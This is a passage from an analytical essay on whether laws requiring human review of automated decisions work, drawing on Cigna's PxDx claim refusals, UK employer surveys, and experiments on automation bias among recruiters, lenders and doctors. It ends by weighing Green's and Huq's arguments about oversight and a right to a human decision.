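Doctors at the insurer Cigna signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files, according to internal documents and former employees cited by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. A system called PxDx compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it, and the doctors signed refusals where the two did not match. In two months of 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 of them. The same doctor signed a PxDx refusal to pay $350 for a blood test that Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain, had in 2021. The letter said the test was not "medically necessary", although it had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency.

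Cigna called it "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Cigna (2023) later said that its PxDx software matches codes and is neither AI nor an algorithm. According to the company, it reviews these claims only after treatment, so nobody goes without care. It also said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the refusals make up less than 1% of all claims. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

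Most of this reply concerns the stakes, and that part is somewhat persuasive. A bill for a few hundred dollars after treatment is a lesser harm than a refused operation, and a court applying a test like Article 22's might not find every such bill significant. The label matters less, since Article 22 covers simple programs too. The reply doesn't address how long the doctors took. If the reported figures are right, their signatures would fail all the regulators' tests for meaningful involvement. California now also requires a licensed professional to consider the patient's own record before refusing care on medical grounds.

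Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal these refusals. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though only a test could have revealed one. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. The second doctor apparently consulted the records, so speed cannot explain that mistake. Anyone designing a right to human review has to decide whether the reviewer may work for the organisation that made the decision.

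Reversal rates suggest how many wrong refusals stand. A congressional letter to Cigna, reported by ProPublica, said that about 80% of certain refusals to approve treatment in advance were overturned, though these figures did not come from Cigna's commercial plans. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans for older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals, which reversed about 307,000 refusals, or nearly one in ten. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it doesn't follow that 80% of the unappealed refusals were wrong too.

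The same newsletter describes internal documents from a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, whose software predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. The company set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If the account is accurate, employees could hardly use their power to depart from the software's predictions.

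Neither dispute is over. On 30 October 2026, patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue Cigna as a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### What British employers believe they do

Organisations' own reports are more reassuring. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey in which 84% of businesses that had adopted AI said they checked its output. About 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% had no oversight. But the survey covers all uses of AI, including many that involve no decisions about people.

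*Recruitment rewired*, for which the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, found that many employers probably rely on solely automated decisions in recruitment. Most of the employers it spoke to had thought that their tools only supported decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Some did involve people, but the regulator had to remind them to do so for all candidates at the same stage.

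These employers volunteered, and the regulator didn't audit them, so the finding is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But it does show that an employer can sincerely report human oversight and have none that would count as meaningful. The same misunderstanding may distort official statistics. Only 1% of British businesses told the government in 2024 that they used automated decision-making, but the ICO points out that many businesses classify their systems as decision support.

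### Recruiters and lenders under observation

Researchers can rarely tell from field data what a reviewer would have decided without the software, but they can in an experiment, where they control who sees which advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the Polytechnic University of Valencia, ran a large experiment of this kind in 2023 and published it as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

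The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play an investment game in which they could repay a lender or keep the money. They then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the same countries and showed each professional 12 pairs of these participants. The professionals saw each participant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose whom to hire or lend to. Recruiters earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the person they chose had repaid more.

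One group chose without help. Another saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The last group saw grades from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

Without a program, the professionals favoured women. The fair program removed that preference, while the generic one led them to favour men and disadvantage Italians. Despite the warning, they were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one, but they did not follow either one closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either program.

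The professionals ignored much of the advice but still absorbed its bias. They were plainly involved by the standard of real influence, so Article 22 would not have applied to their choices. The AI Act asks software to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. The result casts doubt on their ability to do so, since these professionals had been warned about the program.

The professionals in the experiment saw exactly the facts that the program had used, so they could not bring in anything new. This limit matters for the law because it means the experiment tells us little about reviewers like Luis, whose mistake with Dana was not opening a file he could have opened. The stakes were also only a few euros. Several themes from interviews with 13 participants came closer to working life. Participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, wanted guidance on when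 to overrule a program, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had just made them alert to the problem. If that explanation is right, awareness can help officials, but a training course would remind them less strongly than a national scandal did.

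A Danish study gives the best evidence that people can improve on a machine's suggestions. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Software suggested candidates for each vacancy, and the recruiter could look at that list first or go straight to searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs, which hid names, photos and gender. Suitably qualified men and women had the least equal chances of selection in the software's own lists. Their chances were more equal when recruiters worked alone, and most equal when recruiters looked at the list and then searched for themselves.

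The recruiters chose which lists to consult, often according to how hard the vacancy seemed, so the groups of vacancies may differ in other ways. Kaya also works for Jobindex, and the company doesn't know who eventually got the jobs. Still, these recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy on average and could go beyond what the software offered, while a Polish counsellor had four minutes and a list of answers that someone else had written.

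### Doctors who see a wrong answer

Medicine allows clearer tests of human review, because researchers usually know the right diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

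| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers deliberately made the suggestions wrong in 30% of cases, and a hospital would soon stop using a product with that error rate.

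More accurate tools do much less damage in trials. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists assessed lung samples with and without a program's help. The program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologists' accuracy fell in 32 cases after they saw the program's answer, and 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of adopting its error. Their accuracy improved more often than it fell.

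The balance between corrected and introduced errors was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 assessments made with AI support, they switched to the program's view on whether the share was above or below 25%. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make these bad switches more frequent, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger. If that holds elsewhere, giving reviewers more time may limit the harm without making them defer less often.

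People also vary widely in how much they defer. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The study contrasts this with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind. One explanation is that specialists can form their own view of images they know well. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, supports this, reporting that people defer more when an output is hard to check. It also reports that explanations from the software don't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

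Training does not fully solve the problem either. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed marked automation bias even when the model was wrong.

These findings weaken the case for the law's reliance on training and displayed reasons, since neither guarantees that a reviewer will spot an error. An explanation may be more useful to the person affected than to the reviewer. A recruiter who reads that the software gave Ines no points for her degree may find that plausible, while Ines knows at once that it is wrong.

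### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argues that this evidence counts against the laws themselves. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that such policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and escape accountability for the harm. A public body can buy a poor tool and present the official overseeing it as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame for failing to notice.

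Green proposed moving the check from the individual case to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could adopt the tool only after public review and approval of the justification.

In Poland, the ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a court ruled against it in 2016. Reviewers could have asked beforehand how a counsellor with 234 clients was supposed to examine each profile, and a trial in a few job centres would probably have shown that counsellors did not examine each one.

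Under Green's proposal, a reviewing body can still approve documents as mechanically as a clerk approves profiles, and it reviews the tool before anyone knows how it will perform under pressure. Green also wrote about government. No public process exists for approving a logistics company's software, and it is hard to see who would run one for every employer. The closest requirement in the AI Act is that some deployers must assess a system's effects on people's rights, but they carry out that assessment themselves.

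Green's point about blame applies better to some laws than to others. Under the GDPR the organisation remains liable, and the regulator fined Uber, not an employee of its risk team. But a company that can show human involvement escapes Article 22 altogether, which is the objection Wilson and colleagues make to the GDPR. A regulator can narrow this loophole by asking for proof that the involvement changed something, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did. That proof is close to the evidence Green wanted in advance.

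### Designing a review that finds mistakes

Defenders of human review reply that most of the failures above come from bad design. For example, a counsellor who has to give reasons only when disagreeing with the program will tend to agree with it. An easy fix would be for the program to ask for a sentence of reasons either way.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that doctors make their own assessment before they see the software's, train with deliberately wrong recommendations, and pause when the output contradicts what they find at the bedside. Outside hospitals, assessing first may save no work, because a recruiter who assesses every application before she sees its score has done the whole job by hand. She could instead do this for a random tenth of the applications and compare her assessments with the scores. The Danish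 results are a reason not to make one order of work compulsory, because the recruiters there did best when they saw the suggestions first and then searched for themselves.

Planted errors help with a problem that grows as software improves. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that the ability to overrule a system "decays precisely when the system is good". Suppose a recruiter checks 50 rejections a day and the software is wrong once in 200. She meets a real error about every four days and may stop expecting one. If her employer adds two planted errors a day, she meets nine times as many errors. But planted errors resemble mistakes that somebody has thought of, so a company that had never suspected a problem with foreign degrees would not plant errors of that kind.

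Monitoring outcomes across many cases can reveal faults that reviewers cannot see in a single file. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) draws on the Joint Research Centre's experiment to recommend moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that continuously monitors results and gives reviewers data on their own performance.

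Often, though, results are known for only some decisions. A lender finds out whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. It could learn more by accepting a small random group of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, at some cost. In hiring, people may not even agree on which decision was right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an overseer who must protect job candidates' fundamental rights has to apply discrimination law, which relies more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. That makes it difficult to prove that automation bias distorted the overseer's decision. A regulator could reasonably demand error rates from a company that detects fraud, but not from one that selects managers.

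### When the software is more accurate than the person

The strongest argument against the bans applies even if all these improvements work and the reviewer pays full attention. If the software is right more often than she is, her corrections may do more harm than good, and the law forces an organisation to make worse decisions.

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. Wilson and colleagues report that in these experiments the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, with gains in creative tasks and losses in decisions. Adding people lowered performance where the AI was better than they were, while combinations gained where people were better. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, before the present generation of models.

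Newer trials with doctors had similar results, although they tested a slightly different question. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In one, doctors with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, did not diagnose statistically significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, while the model alone did very well. In another, GPT-4 improved doctors' scores on managing patients, but they needed more time and did not necessarily beat the model. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors used an AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both approaches improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but the teams did not reliably beat the AI working alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) states its two findings in its title.

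Suppose each case has a right answer, yes or no. A reviewer improves accuracy only if she overturns more wrong results than correct ones. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and she corrects a share *c* of its errors but overturns a share *f* of its correct results, then *e* × *c* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. The table shows what this requires of a reviewer who corrects half of all errors.

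| Share of results that are wrong | Correct results for each wrong one | Most correct results she may overturn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |

If software makes one error in every 100 cases, a reviewer who catches half the errors adds more than she removes once she wrongly overturns more than one correct result in 200. Few people are consistent enough to stay below that rate. Article 22 can make this worse. To prove that its reviewers have real influence, a company needs examples of them disagreeing with the software, and the more accurate the software is, the more of those disagreements will be mistakes.

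The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but legislators usually don't. If wrongly refusing an applicant is five times as bad as wrongly accepting one, a reviewer who looks only at refusals can overturn up to 13% of the correct refusals in the middle row and still do more good than harm. California similarly bans software from making medical refusals but not approvals.

The argument also assumes that people know how accurate the software is. Its accuracy score may be based on biased past decisions or leave out the people it handles worst. The software that rejected Ines could have been right about 96% of the applicants it rejected but wrong about most of those with foreign degrees. The comparison also changes if the reviewer has information the software lacks. Dana's attendance software counted her missed shifts perfectly, but making it more accurate would not have revealed that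 her leave was approved.

The evidence gives little reason to require human approval when the reviewer has only the same data as an accurate program, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. But a reviewer who can question the applicant or open another file has a real chance of improving the result, which suggests that human review shouldn't be abolished altogether. A ban on solely automated decisions covers both situations. Review on request directs human effort better, but it helps only people who ask.

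### Responsibility and a right to a human decision

Besides accuracy, another reason to involve a person is to keep somebody responsible, as the French senators of 1977 wanted. On this view, someone should answer for a dismissal or a refused treatment, and be able to give reasons and face questions.

Van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's name, but on the reported facts nobody had considered his case. A rule that requires only a signature gives the applicant someone to blame, but it can be met without anyone making a judgement. To be responsible in the sense the senators meant, the person signing must have known enough to decide otherwise. Meeting that standard takes time and information for each case, so it is expensive.

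In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considered four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision: that human decisions are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machines fail to treat people as individuals, and that automation harms society more widely. He concluded that none of them justifies such a right. He argued that people would usually be better served by a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that they could enforce in court. In a well-calibrated credit model, for example, about 10% of the borrowers given a 10% risk of default do default.

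Huq's objection to a general right to a human decision is persuasive. Human decision-makers also judge people by type, often hide their reasons, and can be less accurate than software. Part of the argument that this right lets people participate in decisions about them has weakened since he wrote, because a language model can now process an applicant's letter and generate questions and a written answer.

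However, calibration protects people as members of a group. When a model gives 100 borrowers a 10% risk of default, the 90 who will repay get the same score as the 10 who won't. Any of the 90 may know a fact that would set her apart. Unlike a right to a calibrated score, a right to be heard by someone who can act on that fact would help her. This is the strongest argument for human review, but it supports having a person reconsider decisions more clearly than having a person approve every decision in advance.

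Experiments on accuracy can't refute the view that being judged by a machine is wrong in itself, at least when much is at stake. Many people seem to share some of this unease. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 91% of British adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions without human input. That concern doesn't establish a right, but a legislature may give weight to what the public finds acceptable. People who hold this view have the most reason to object to token review. An applicant who wants a human being to judge her gets nothing from a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on her claim, and labeling the decision as human makes it harder for her to find out that no person judged it.
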